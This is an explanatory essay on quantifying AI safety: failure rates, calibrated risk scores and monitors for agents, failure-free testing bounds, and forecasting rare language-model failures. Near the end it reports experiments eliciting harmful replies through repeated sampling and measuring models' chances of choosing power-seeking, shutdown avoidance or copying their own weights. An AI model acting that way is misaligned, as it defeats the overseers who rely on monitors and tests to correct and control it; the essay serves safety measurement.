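# Failure Rates and Per-Decision Risk Scores in AI Safety Assurance

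## Two kinds of safety claim

Safety assurance means giving a developer, a regulator or a customer good grounds to believe that a system is safe enough to use. In the nuclear industry and several others, the result is a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A safety case makes one broad claim, supported by narrower claims that rest on test results and analyses. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) notes that British regulation requires safety cases for nuclear energy, and applies the method to machine learning, where many of the narrower claims are statements of probability.

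Safety claims about an AI system come in two kinds. A developer can claim that only a small share of the system's actions go wrong. Or a developer can claim to know, before each action, how likely it is to go wrong, and to stop it when the risk is too high. The phrase "probability of failure" appears in both claims, so they are easy to confuse, but they rest on different evidence and support different decisions.

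### An agent that takes a million actions a day

An AI agent is an AI model with tools that let it run code, send messages or change records. A hypothetical agent takes 1,000,000 actions a day. It could undo 990,000 of them if something went wrong. The other 10,000 are irreversible, such as making a payment, deleting a backup or emailing a customer. Ten actions a day fail, a failure rate of one in 100,000.

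Suppose all ten failures are irreversible actions. The failure rate is then 10 in 10,000, or 1 in 1,000, among irreversible actions and zero among reversible ones. The overall rate of 1 in 100,000 is still correct, but the rate among irreversible actions is a hundred times higher. A guarantee of 1 in 100,000 would be marginal, meaning that it holds on average over all cases. A guarantee of 1 in 1,000 for irreversible actions would be conditional, meaning that it holds within a given group or for a given input.

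The proportions are close to real ones. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used the company's model Claude to classify 998,481 tool calls, sampled at random from the traffic of thousands of customers. About 0.8% of the calls, or roughly 8,000, appeared to be irreversible. The paper did not count failures, so the ten failures here are invented. It did warn that reassuring averages can hide the deployments with the most risk and the most autonomy.

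### Failure rates and the inputs behind them

A decision, in what follows, is one output or action that somebody can judge a failure or not. The failure rate is the share of decisions, drawn from a stated population, that are failures. Software engineers describe that population with an operational profile, the distribution of inputs that a system meets in use. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, gives the textbook formula for software that responds to separate requests. Let p(x) be the probability that the next input is x, and let F(x) be 1 if the software fails on x and 0 if it does not. Then, summing over all possible inputs,

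failure rate = Σ p(x) · F(x)

How much a fault adds to the failure rate depends on how often inputs trigger it. In Adams's study of nine IBM software products, which Zhao describes, about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure on average about once in 5,000 years of running. Removing a hundred such faults lowers the failure rate by 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years lowers it by 0.2.

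The failure rate therefore depends on both the system and its users. Zhao takes an example from *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025), in which GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading-comprehension questions and 55.2% on another. A user who asks nine questions of the easier kind for every hard one would get about 13% wrong answers. With the mix reversed, about 41% would be wrong.

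Test results have the same dependence built in, and the formal definition in Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, makes it easy to see. Burton starts from a contract: whenever an input satisfies certain assumptions (the road is dry, say), the output must satisfy certain guarantees. The system is acceptably safe if the probability of meeting the guarantees, over the real distribution of inputs, reaches a set threshold. For anything as open as driving, nobody can fully characterise that distribution. Testers fall back on a proxy:

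measured failure rate = (tested inputs that satisfy the assumptions but whose outputs break the guarantees) ÷ (tested inputs that satisfy the assumptions)

The operational profile has dropped out. Every tested input counts once, as if all inputs were equally likely, and so the answer depends on who chose the inputs. Consider three test suites for the agent, each of 20,000 actions:

| Test suite | Irreversible actions | Expected failures | Expected measured rate |
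|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled in proportion to use | 200 | 0.2 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Half irreversible, half reversible | 10,000 | 10 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Reversible only | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The half-and-half suite is reasonable because testers who want to find faults should concentrate their tests where faults are likely. If they know how often each group occurs in use, they can still recover the overall failure rate in use by weighting each group's rate by that frequency: 0.01 × 1/1,000 + 0.99 × 0 = 1/100,000. If they instead sample in proportion to use, they need hundreds of thousands of trials to demonstrate a rate this low, even if no trial fails.

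### From single risks to the average

A per-decision risk score is a number attached to one decision, meant as the probability that this decision is a failure. It estimates the true risk r(x), the probability of failure given what can be known about decision x. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025), a survey of the theory of probabilistic prediction, stresses the difficulty that we can observe whether a decision failed but never the probability that it would. In practice, people estimate the risk from a reference class, a set of similar cases, and use the frequency of failure in that set as the probability for the single case.

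The true risks determine the failure rate. The chance that the next decision is x and fails is p(x) times r(x), and adding up over all x gives

failure rate = Σ p(x) · r(x)

The failure rate is the average of the true per-decision risks over the operational profile. Zhao's formula is the special case in which the software either always fails or never fails on a given input. A language model whose output is partly random can fail on one run and succeed on the next with the same input, so r(x) can be anywhere between 0 and 1.

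Nothing in the identity allows anyone to work backwards from the average to the single risks. Here are four ways in which the agent could come by its ten expected failures a day:

| How the risk is spread | Failures averted by stopping the 10 riskiest actions | Failures averted by stopping the 10,000 riskiest |
|---|---|---|
| Every action carries 1 in 100,000 | 0.0001 | 0.1 |
| Irreversible actions carry 1 in 2,000, reversible ones 1 in 198,000 | 0.005 | 5 |
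| Irreversible actions carry 1 in 1,000, reversible ones nothing | 0.01 | 10 |
| Ten actions are certain to fail, the rest are safe | 10 | 10 |

A test of the average failure rate cannot distinguish these agents. The difference matters for catching individual failures, because when risk is spread evenly, no decision is riskier than any other and risk scores cannot single out the ones that will fail.

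An early form of the identity appears in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985). Eckhardt and Lee asked whether several independently written programs, voting on each answer, would fail less often than one. For each input, they considered the proportion of programmers whose program would fail on it. The average of that proportion over the inputs in use is the expected failure probability of a single program. The probability that two programs fail together is the average of its square, which equals the squared mean plus the variance. If every input carries a risk of 1 in 100,000, two programs fail together once in 10 billion inputs. If the same average risk is concentrated on 1% of the inputs, at 1 in 1,000 each, they fail together once in 100 million inputs, a hundred times as often. Concentrated risk therefore makes a second program a less reliable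 backup, though it helps someone who can see where the risk is and stop those actions.

The identity also explains why good scores do not by themselves give a failure rate. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues object that methods for measuring uncertainty about individual inputs leave out operational reliability. These methods lack p(x), which is how often each input will occur.

### Deciding about the system, deciding about the action

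A failure rate supports decisions about the system as a whole, such as whether to release or license it. Zhao gives the example of a customer-support model whose operator accepts a given version for billing disputes only if the upper 95% confidence bound on the probability of a serious failure per conversation is below 2.5%. The threshold is made up, but the criterion has the right form because it specifies the users, the unit, the severity and the strength of evidence. It also sets a risk budget, which is the highest failure rate allowed for a stated class of decisions. The person approving the release does not need to know which conversations will go badly.

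That knowledge matters when the agent is about to delete a database. The system can either let the action run or abstain, which means withholding a decision, or passing it to a person or a fallback, because its score is too high. Gopalan and Hu illustrate the old rule for choosing with an umbrella. If carrying one on a dry day is a loss of 0.1 and getting caught in the rain without one is a loss of 0.9, it is worth carrying whenever the chance of rain is at least 0.1. For the agent, suppose a needless human review costs $1, a failure costs $5,000, and the action's risk of failure is r. Review is worthwhile when r × 5,000 is at least (1 − r) × 1, which means when r is at least 1 in 5,001. An action with a risk of 1 in 1,000 should therefore go to a person, but one with a risk of 1 in 100,000 should not.

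A system's failure rate depends on how its abstentions are counted. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, would count it as a success when a system notices that its reasoning is incomplete or unsupported and hands the case to a person. That is sensible for the cases they have in mind, but applied without limit, it would give a perfect record to an agent that hands over everything. A failure rate for a system that abstains therefore means little unless the abstention rate is reported with it.

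### Calibrated and useless

The usual requirement for taking a score at face value is calibration, which means that among decisions given score s, a fraction s turn out to be failures. If the agent's monitor gives 5,000 actions a score of 1 in 1,000, about five of them should fail. Gopalan and Hu show that someone who must act on a calibrated score alone can apply the umbrella rule to it as if it were the true risk.

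Now give every one of the agent's million actions the same score, 1 in 100,000. Ten in a million fail, as predicted, so the score is perfectly calibrated. It is also useless for choosing which action to stop. At the threshold of 1 in 5,001 nothing goes to review, and all ten failures happen, at $50,000 a day. Lower the threshold far enough and all million actions go to review. Compare a score of 1 in 1,000 for irreversible actions and zero for the others, which is calibrated too. It sends 10,000 actions to review, at a cost of $9,990, and averts all ten failures if the reviewers make no mistakes. (Real reviewers and monitors have a miss rate, the share of true failures they let through, which eats into the saving.)

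Measuring calibration more carefully does not reveal when a system gives every decision the same risk score. According to *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025), on the calibration measures known until then, a forecaster who always reports the base rate gets an error at least as low as one who honestly reports a different probability for each case.

The constant score lacks discrimination, the ability to tell failures from successes. A common measure of discrimination is the share of failure-success pairs in which the failure has the higher risk score. Guessing gets half the pairs right, and so does a constant score if ties count as half. A score can also discriminate without being calibrated. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) describes a model that scores every positive case slightly above 0.5 and every negative case slightly below. Applied to the agent,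 such a score would rank all ten failures above every success but predict about half a million failures a day.

Calibration and discrimination can also diverge in real agents. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) had 15 models rate their confidence after each task. Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination has generally improved on a simulated customer-service benchmark, but not noticeably on a benchmark of general assistant tasks, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. The benchmarks had only 26 and 165 tasks, so the evidence for a trend is weak, but it is enough to caution against taking good calibration as a sign that a model's confidence ratings separate its right answers from its wrong ones.

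Anthropic's tool-call study shows a third possibility. Claude scored the risk of each call from 1 (no consequences if something went wrong) to 10 (possible substantial harm). The researchers consider the scores more useful for comparing actions than as absolute measures. The scores also reflect how bad a failure could be more than how likely it is. They can help people decide which calls to examine first, but their average is not a failure rate.

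### When yesterday's evidence stops applying

Both claims apply evidence from past decisions to future ones. This usually relies on exchangeability, the assumption that shuffling test and deployment cases would not change their joint distribution. If someone mixed last month's actions with next month's, no statistical test could reliably tell them apart. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) uses a weaker assumption. It divides the inputs into groups by features that predict difficulty, such as the type of task, and requires exchangeability in difficulty only within each group. The mix of groups can then change, as long as the failure rate within each group stays the same.

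Distribution shift is a change between the data used for testing or calibration and the data encountered in use. Its effects depend on the kind of shift. Suppose customers start using the agent for payments, and irreversible actions rise from 1% of the total to 5%. The agent now fails 50 times a day, a rate of 1 in 20,000, even though the agent itself has not changed. The constant score is now too low by a factor of five. The score that separates irreversible from reversible actions is still calibrated, because the risk within each group is the same as before.

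A score that depends on recognising what failures look like is more fragile. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) proves that calibration depends on both the classifier and the balance of positive and negative cases in its data. If failures become five times as common relative to successes, but failures and successes each look the same as before, actions that a monitor scores at 1 in 1,000 will fail about once in 200. The monitor will still rank actions as well as it did before, but every cost-based threshold will be set at the wrong score.

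Either claim may no longer hold after the system itself changes. Pan and colleagues hold that a change of model, prompt, tool or workflow can invalidate earlier evidence, and that the operator must retest whatever the change affects. Zhao's example claim for the customer-support model therefore applies to one version, within a stated period and stated limits on change.

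## What failure-free testing can show

The best possible result of a failure-rate test is a run with no failures. Such a run puts an upper limit on how often the system plausibly fails, and this limit shrinks as the run gets longer, but the run does not prove that the system never fails.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails at a rate p, and testers draw n decisions independently from its operational profile. Each decision succeeds with probability 1 − p, so all n succeed with probability (1 − p)^n. To find an upper bound on p at 95% confidence, set that probability to 5%:

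(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, and so

p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three. A system that failed more often than 3/n would have had less than a 5% chance of passing all n tests. At 99% confidence the 3 becomes 4.6. Turned round, the rule gives the number of failure-free tests that a target requires:

| Target failure rate | Tests for 95% confidence | Tests for 99% confidence |
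|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,600 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 460,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 4.6 million |
| 1 in a billion per hour | 3 billion hours (some 340,000 years) | 4.6 billion hours (some 525,000 years) |

Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, whose work Strigini (2021) cites, calculated that test cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that they cause no more than about one fatality per 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

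The 95% means that a system worse than the target would pass the test at most one time in twenty. It does not mean that a system that has passed is 95% likely to meet the target, because that also depends on what people knew about the system beforehand. Good systems can also fail the test. If the target is one failure in 1,000 decisions, a system that exactly meets it has only a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 tests without a failure. To have a 95% chance, a system needs a failure rate nearly sixty times lower than the target. A single failure in n tests raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 3/n to 4.7/n.

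### Test times for aircraft software

The most quoted requirement for civil airliners is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini note in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993) that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of such a failure in 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

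Butler and Finelli (1993), working at NASA, calculated in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* how long it would take to test software against such requirements. Software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission fails about once in 10 billion hours. A single copy would run for an average of 1,141,550 years before failing. Ten thousand copies running at once would take an average of 114 years to produce one failure, and testers can rarely afford more than ten copies of such expensive systems.

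Reliability growth models do not get round this problem. Programmers repeatedly test a program and fix the bugs they find, and the model extrapolates the falling failure rate to the final version. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment with six programs. Between the removal of the first bug and the sixth, one program's chance of failing on an input fell from 98% to 0.08%. At ten inputs a second, the requirement is about 3 failures in 10^15 inputs. The fitted trend reached that level after the removal of 23 bugs, but testers would need about 340,000 years to find the 23rd, a figure that matches the rule-of-three result only by coincidence. Across the six programs, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, even on the generous assumption that the trend continues far below any observed failure rate.

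Debugging slows down because the faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first. In data that Littlewood and Strigini analysed from a command and control system, total testing time had reached 22 times the system's estimated mean time to failure by the 40th failure, and 70 times by the 130th.

Redundancy is the other obvious remedy. Suppose three teams write the same program separately, the system uses the majority output, and each version fails on one input in a million. At one input a second, if the versions fail independently, the chance that two of them fail together within an hour is about 1 in 100 million. Butler and Finelli point out that without independence, the chance could be anything from zero to about 1 in 100. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more coincident failures than would be expected if the versions failed independently.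 Eckhardt and Lee's theory predicts this when some inputs are harder than others.

Nor can testers establish independence for the versions that matter. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours. Independence would imply coincident failures about once in 10 billion hours. If the true figure were once in 10 million, a test lasting a hundred years would probably still show none, and the testers would overstate the system's reliability by a factor of hundreds. (Littlewood and Rushby later built an argument for two-channel systems on a different kind of independence.)

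Failure-free testing can show more for systems that take few inputs and that testers can run quickly. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system gets one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time for their requirement falls from over a million years to 1.3 years. They set this case aside because flight control does not work that way, but it is closer to the situation of an AI developer, who can run thousands of copies of a model at once. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini agree that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests feasible. They add that other doubts then matter more, such as whether the test set-up is realistic and whether the oracle, the person or program that judges each output, can be trusted. They also reject the fixed numerical limits that others had read into their 1993 paper, because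 what testers can show depends on the system and the available evidence.

### An even chance of as long again

Users are likely to ask whether a system will get through the next day or the next thousand tasks, and a bound on the failure rate does not directly answer that. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues define a language model's reliability as the probability that it will complete the next n tasks without failure. To calculate this probability from test results, an assessor needs a prior, a distribution that expresses what they believed about the failure rate before the test. Bayes' theorem then combines the prior with the results.

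Littlewood and Strigini did the calculation for an assessor with almost no prior knowledge. Let λ be the unknown number of failures per hour, and let every value of λ be equally credible at the start. After t₀ hours without a failure, the assessor's distribution for λ is t₀e^(−λt₀), which favours low rates more strongly the longer the run has lasted. For a given λ, the chance of surviving another t hours is e^(−λt). Averaging over λ gives

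P(no failure in the next t hours) = ∫ e^(−λt) · t₀e^(−λt₀) dλ = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, the probability of surviving without failure is one half. For example, a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failing. An assessor would have to observe a billion failure-free hours before expecting an even chance of a billion more.

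The same formula applies to the agent that takes a million actions a day. After 300,000 failure-free test actions, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1 in 100,000 on its failure rate. The chance of a first day in use without any failure is 300,000 / 1,300,000, or 23%. The two results are compatible, because a rate of 1 in 100,000 would mean ten failures a day.

An assessor with better prior evidence can claim more, but nearly all the confidence has to come from that evidence. Littlewood and Strigini asked what someone would have to believe beforehand to conclude, after 1,000 hours of testing without failure, that a system has a 50% chance of surviving a million hours. In one of their examples, the assessor must already have put that chance at 45.8%, and the test raises it to 50%.

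A developer's record is weak evidence that its next product will be reliable. Littlewood and Strigini treat each past product as a trial that either met its reliability target or did not. If all success probabilities are considered equally likely at the start, then after n successes in n trials the probability that the next product succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes in ten trials, the next product still has a 1 in 12 chance of missing its target.

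British nuclear regulators responded with guidelines that, in the early 1990s, did not allow anyone to assume a failure probability better than 1 in 10,000 demands for safety-critical software. Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (2000) describes the assessment of the protection system at the Sizewell B power station, which was originally required to meet that figure. Experts weighed the development process, the tests and an analysis of the code, and agreed that the evidence supported only 1 in 1,000. A re-examination of the safety case for the whole plant showed that 1 in 1,000 was enough.

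### Assuming the worst that the evidence allows

The usual objection to Bayesian methods in safety work is that they require a prior distribution over every possible failure rate, and nobody has enough evidence to specify one. A prior chosen for convenience can add confidence that the evidence doesn't support. Conservative Bayesian inference is the main response. It starts from the premise, set out in Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues' *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011), that experts can rarely be certain of a safety claim.

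Strigini (2025) shows why doubt about an analysis matters. Suppose an analyst is 90% sure that the probability of a mishap per mission is 1 in 10 million, but if the analysis is wrong, the probability could be 1 in 100. The probability to act on is then 0.9 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.1 × 10⁻², or about 1 in 1,000, and almost all of it comes from the 10% doubt.

The method has the assessor state only the few beliefs that the evidence supports. It then considers every prior that fits them, updates each one on the test results, and reports the lowest confidence that any of them gives. Take the simplest case, which Salako and Zhao (2022) review in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, and apply it to the agent. The assessor is 90% confident, before testing, that the failure rate is at most 1 in a million, and wants 95% confidence that it is at most 1 in 100,000. The worst prior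 puts the 90% at exactly 1 in a million and the other 10% just above 1 in 100,000, where an unacceptable system has its best chance of passing. After n clean tests, the confidence is

0.9(1 − 10⁻⁶)^n / [0.9(1 − 10⁻⁶)^n + 0.1(1 − 10⁻⁵)^n]

which reaches 95% at about 83,000 tests, against 300,000 by the rule of three. If the assessor starts only 50% confident, the number is 327,000. The saving comes entirely from the initial belief.

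A vaguer prior can also make the method require far more testing than ordinary Bayesian inference. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, consider software that must have a 99% chance of handling its next 46 demands correctly. If every failure rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely in advance, 4,602 failure-free demands are enough. They then keep only three probabilities from that prior: one in a million that the failure rate is below 1 in a million, 99 in a million that it is between 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000, and 99.99% that it is higher. The number of failure-free demands needed rises to 46,861.

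The extra tests guard against the possibility that the system's failure rate is about 1 in 4,200. At 46,861 demands, the worst prior puts all of its 99.99% on that rate. This weakens the claim most because a much worse system would almost certainly have failed the test, and a much better one would probably survive the next 46 demands. A system with this rate has only about a 1 in 68,000 chance of passing the test, but the assessor initially gave so little probability to anything better that it remains a plausible explanation for the pass.

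Nobody actually holds such a prior. Salako and Muhammad regard it as the most critical reading of the evidence that the stated beliefs permit. It can be harsh, because if the assessor's beliefs do not distinguish a failure rate of 1 in a million from one of, say, 1 in 4,000, then after one failure no number of later successes will restore the claim.

Conservative inference does not remove the obstacle that Butler and Finelli described. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) conclude that, for extreme requirements, the other evidence would have to justify very strong prior beliefs. They look for some of that evidence in separate safety subsystems that contain no machine learning and that engineers can verify by conventional means. Conservative inference requires assessors to state how strong their prior beliefs are,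 so that others can dispute them.

### Earning wider use

If testers cannot establish a very low failure rate before release, some of the evidence has to come from use. According to *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025), developers of autonomous vehicles commonly start on a small scale and expand if there are no surprises. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, turn this practice into a calculation. The operator first runs a small fleet for a limited period, at a risk that the prior evidence justifies. If nothing goes wrong, the operator updates the bound, and the better bound justifies a larger fleet or a longer period.

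How fast the fleet can grow depends on what the assessor believed at the start. With Littlewood and Strigini's ignorant prior, an operator who accepts a 1% chance of failure in the next stage can make that stage only about a hundredth as long as all operation so far. Suppose instead that the assessor is 90% sure the system contains no dangerous fault and assumes the worst about the other 10%. By a formula that Salako and Muhammad give, the next stage can then be as long as all previous operation and still have at least a 97% chance of passing without failure.

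That belief is reasonable for a small, verified shutdown program, but hard to defend for a language model whose developers know it makes mistakes. If the assessor has stated no other belief, a single failure reduces the guaranteed minimum chance of future success to zero.

The plan also exposes the first users to the system when least is known about it. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept that this may be the right decision, as long as everyone recognises it as a social and political choice about acceptable risk and nobody overstates the technical evidence to justify it. Limiting use limits the danger only if harm grows with the scale of use. Ten cars can cause only a few accidents, but a single copy of an agent with access to the wrong system could do great damage. Early use must also resemble later use, even though the purpose of the plan is to move on to new users and places.

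### Tests that stand or fall together

The bound from the rule of three depends on the number of independent tests. Suppose 3,000 test actions come from 30 conversations of 100 actions each, and that each conversation either goes wrong throughout or not at all. The testers have then run 30 independent tests, so the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1 in 10, not the 1 in 1,000 that 3,000 independent tests would give.

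Salako and Zhao collect reasons to expect such clustering. A sudden change in driving conditions can lead a car into a series of mistakes, and an error that corrupts a program's internal state makes another error more likely. Successes cluster too, so a long run without failures could mean that the system is reliable or that the tests all fell within a stretch of easy conditions.

Because of this second explanation, a long run of failure-free tests can eventually lower worst-case confidence. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) compares assessors who are certain of independence with others who have some doubt. As failure-free tests accumulate, everyone's worst-case confidence rises at first. The doubters' confidence later falls towards zero, because ever longer clean runs fit the easy-conditions explanation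 as well as they fit reliability. Salako and Zhao also find cases in which a few failures would have given more confidence than none. They advise assessors to check before testing whether their initial confidence in the system is high enough for a clean run to help.

### New conditions and new versions

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) proposes a way to reuse part of the old evidence when the operational profile changes, whereas developers tend to reuse all of it or none. In the paper's example, a car that has driven through a winter without failure is about to drive in the same city in summer. The assessor is 80% confident, for each season, that the car fails in at most 1 in 10,000 traffic scenarios, and 90% confident that it is no worse in summer than in winter. The aim is to show that it fails in at most 1 in 1,000 summer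 scenarios.

With 200 failure-free summer scenarios and no winter evidence, the worst-case confidence is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises it to 89.9%, about as much as 120 more summer scenarios would. Further winter driving adds less and less. The ratio of roughly eight winter scenarios to one summer scenario depends on the 90% figure, which is a judgement based on adverse scenarios making up 9% of summer driving and 14% of winter driving. An assessor who expected summer to be harder would not have this basis for applying the winter evidence to summer.

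The example assumes that the car's software stays fixed, and its authors leave updates to future work. Salako and Muhammad's 2026 results likewise apply only between significant updates. This is a severe restriction for AI models, which developers replace often. If the agent with a million actions a day gets a new model every 30 days, each version completes 30 million actions. Even if none fails, the rule of three can support a bound on the failure rate no lower than 1 in 10 million, and only on the version's last day. A bound of 1 in a billion would require the same version to run without failure for more than eight years.

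Small repairs raise the same difficulty. Littlewood recommends treating a program after a fix as a new program and counting only the failure-free operation since then, because there is no limit to the harm a bad fix can do. Salako and Muhammad (2025) cite a result that makes this rule look too lenient. Under the uniform prior in their example, someone who keeps the failure in the record and assumes that the fix changed nothing needs 9,229 demands in total. Restarting the count after a failure during the first 4,602 demands always takes fewer in total. Neither rule is safe in every case, because restarting discards evidence that the system was unreliable, and keeping the old record assumes that the fix has not made it worse.

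### Failures that nobody records

A test without recorded failures may still have contained some. If the judge of the outputs has a miss rate m, a failure enters the record with probability (1 − m)p, and the bound becomes

p ≈ 3 / [(1 − m)n]

A judge who misses half the failures doubles the bound on the failure rate, and one who misses 90% multiplies it by ten. If the judge never recognises a certain kind of failure, the test puts no limit on how often it occurs, however long the run. Doubts about oracles therefore matter more as tests become easier to run, because more tests reduce the statistical uncertainty but not the miss rate.

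Failure records that omit details can mislead even when the count is right. Salako and Muhammad's 2026 paper considers a safety monitor in an autonomous vehicle that can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger. Some logs record only that the monitor failed, without the type. The missing detail makes no difference until a failure occurs, but it can then greatly affect how much more testing is needed. In one of their scenarios, the monitor makes about 900 billion correct decisions, enough to support a certain bound at 95% confidence, and then fails once. An assessor who takes the two types into account needs about 10 trillion further successes to regain that confidence, roughly a thousand times as many as one who ignores them.

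With weaker prior beliefs, no number of failure-free tests is enough. An assessor who thinks it possible that a good monitor would practically never fail in one particular way must treat a single failure of that type as strong evidence that the monitor is bad. The method is guaranteed to give the most cautious answer only for the data and statistical model that assessors put in, so those who use the coarser log get an optimistic answer.

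Safeguards can also deprive testers of evidence they need. If the monitor brakes and no collision follows, testers cannot tell from the log whether there would have been one otherwise. Analysts have to simulate what would have happened without the braking, and the result depends on how well they model the other drivers. Salako and Muhammad assume that each case is already labelled correctly, and they list wrong labels and uncertain failure counts among the problems their method does not cover.

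## Estimating rare failures of language models

Failure-free testing gives an upper limit on a failure rate. To estimate the rate itself, testers usually have to observe failures, which takes far more tests. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, calculate that estimating a rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of one-tenth of the rate takes about 10 million samples. By the rule of three, 300,000 tests without a failure would be enough to set an upper limit of 1 in 100,000.

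Testers can estimate rare failure rates without waiting for failures in use. They can extrapolate from small risks they have measured, replay real conversations with a new model before its release, or steer their tests towards failures and correct for the steering. All three approaches must account for chance in both the query a user sends and the reply the model generates. The reply varies because a language model usually picks each token (a word or part of a word) at random from a distribution. In the identity given earlier, failure rate = Σ p(x) · r(x), p(x) represents the chance in the query and r(x) the chance in the reply.

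### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) starts from the elicitation probability r(x), the chance that a given query x produces the behaviour in question. A single reply shows only whether the behaviour occurred that time, so a thousand queries that all pass a test look alike even if their elicitation probabilities are very different.

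*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) shows that testing only one reply per request can miss harmful replies. The researchers gave 313 harmful requests to five small models with safety training. When Llama-3.1-8B gave one reply to each request, always choosing the most likely next token, 1.6% of the requests got a harmful reply. When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled replies to each, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful reply.

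Much of the risk in a large deployment comes from the queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, and some of these will be riskier than any query in the test. Jones and colleagues forecast them with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the upper tail of a distribution approaches one of three standard shapes, whatever the rest of the distribution looks like. Jones and colleagues assume one of these shapes, the Gumbel, for a transformed probability that they call the elicitation score:

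ψ = −ln(−ln r)

The score rises with r. In a Gumbel tail, the share of queries that score above ψ falls exponentially, so the logarithm of that share is a straight line in ψ. If Q(n) is the score that one query in n exceeds, then

ln(1/n) = a · Q(n) + b

The forecasters fit a and b by least squares to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line to larger n. In terms of probabilities, the line implies that each tenfold increase in n multiplies −ln r by the same factor, where r is the probability for the riskiest of n queries.

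Suppose that, in a test of 1,000 queries, one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent shrinks from 6 to 4, or by a factor of two thirds, as the queries become ten times rarer. Applying the same factor for the next two tenfold steps gives 2.67 and then 1.78. The riskiest of 100,000 queries should therefore have an elicitation probability of about 10⁻¹·⁷⁸, or 1 in 60, although the riskiest query in the test would produce the behaviour only about once in 10,000 replies.

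These are probabilities for single queries, but their purpose here is to forecast what happens across a deployment. If n queries with elicitation probabilities r₁ to rₙ each get one reply, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂) … (1 − rₙ)

If each of 500,000 queries carries a 1 in 100,000 risk of failure, at least one failure is 99% likely, and refusing the riskiest few queries would not prevent it.

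Jones and colleagues tested the method on two kinds of behaviour. The first was giving instructions for making 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. A Claude model wrote 100,000 queries for each one. Sampling many replies to every query would have taken too much computation, so most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular sentence of instructions, or of a keyword in it. The second kind was choosing a misaligned action in a multiple-choice question: seeking power, avoiding shutdown, or copying the model's own weights elsewhere. These tests used 100,000 different system prompts (standing instructions from a developer) instead of the queries.

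For the dangerous substances, the Gumbel method used 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000. Its predictions were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but its average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so some misses must have been very wide. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the Gumbel method. In a smaller experiment that sampled whole replies and searched them for the keyword, the Gumbel method's average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude. For the multiple-choice questions, its forecasts of the highest probability were off by 0.05 on average.

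The deployments in these experiments were at most about three orders of magnitude larger than the tests, while going from a thousand queries to a billion would take six. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend that far, but have not checked because finding the true answer would take too much computation. They also assume that deployment queries come from the same distribution as test queries, which is false if users adapt their attacks to the model.

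Even when the test queries and the queries in use come from the same distribution, extrapolation is reliable only if the highest scores in the test belong to the same tail as the worst queries in use. Suppose one query in 50,000 contains a phrase that makes the model fail every time. A test of 1,000 queries has a 98% chance of containing no such query, and a line fitted to the other queries would not reflect the failures that the phrase causes.

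### Replaying real conversations

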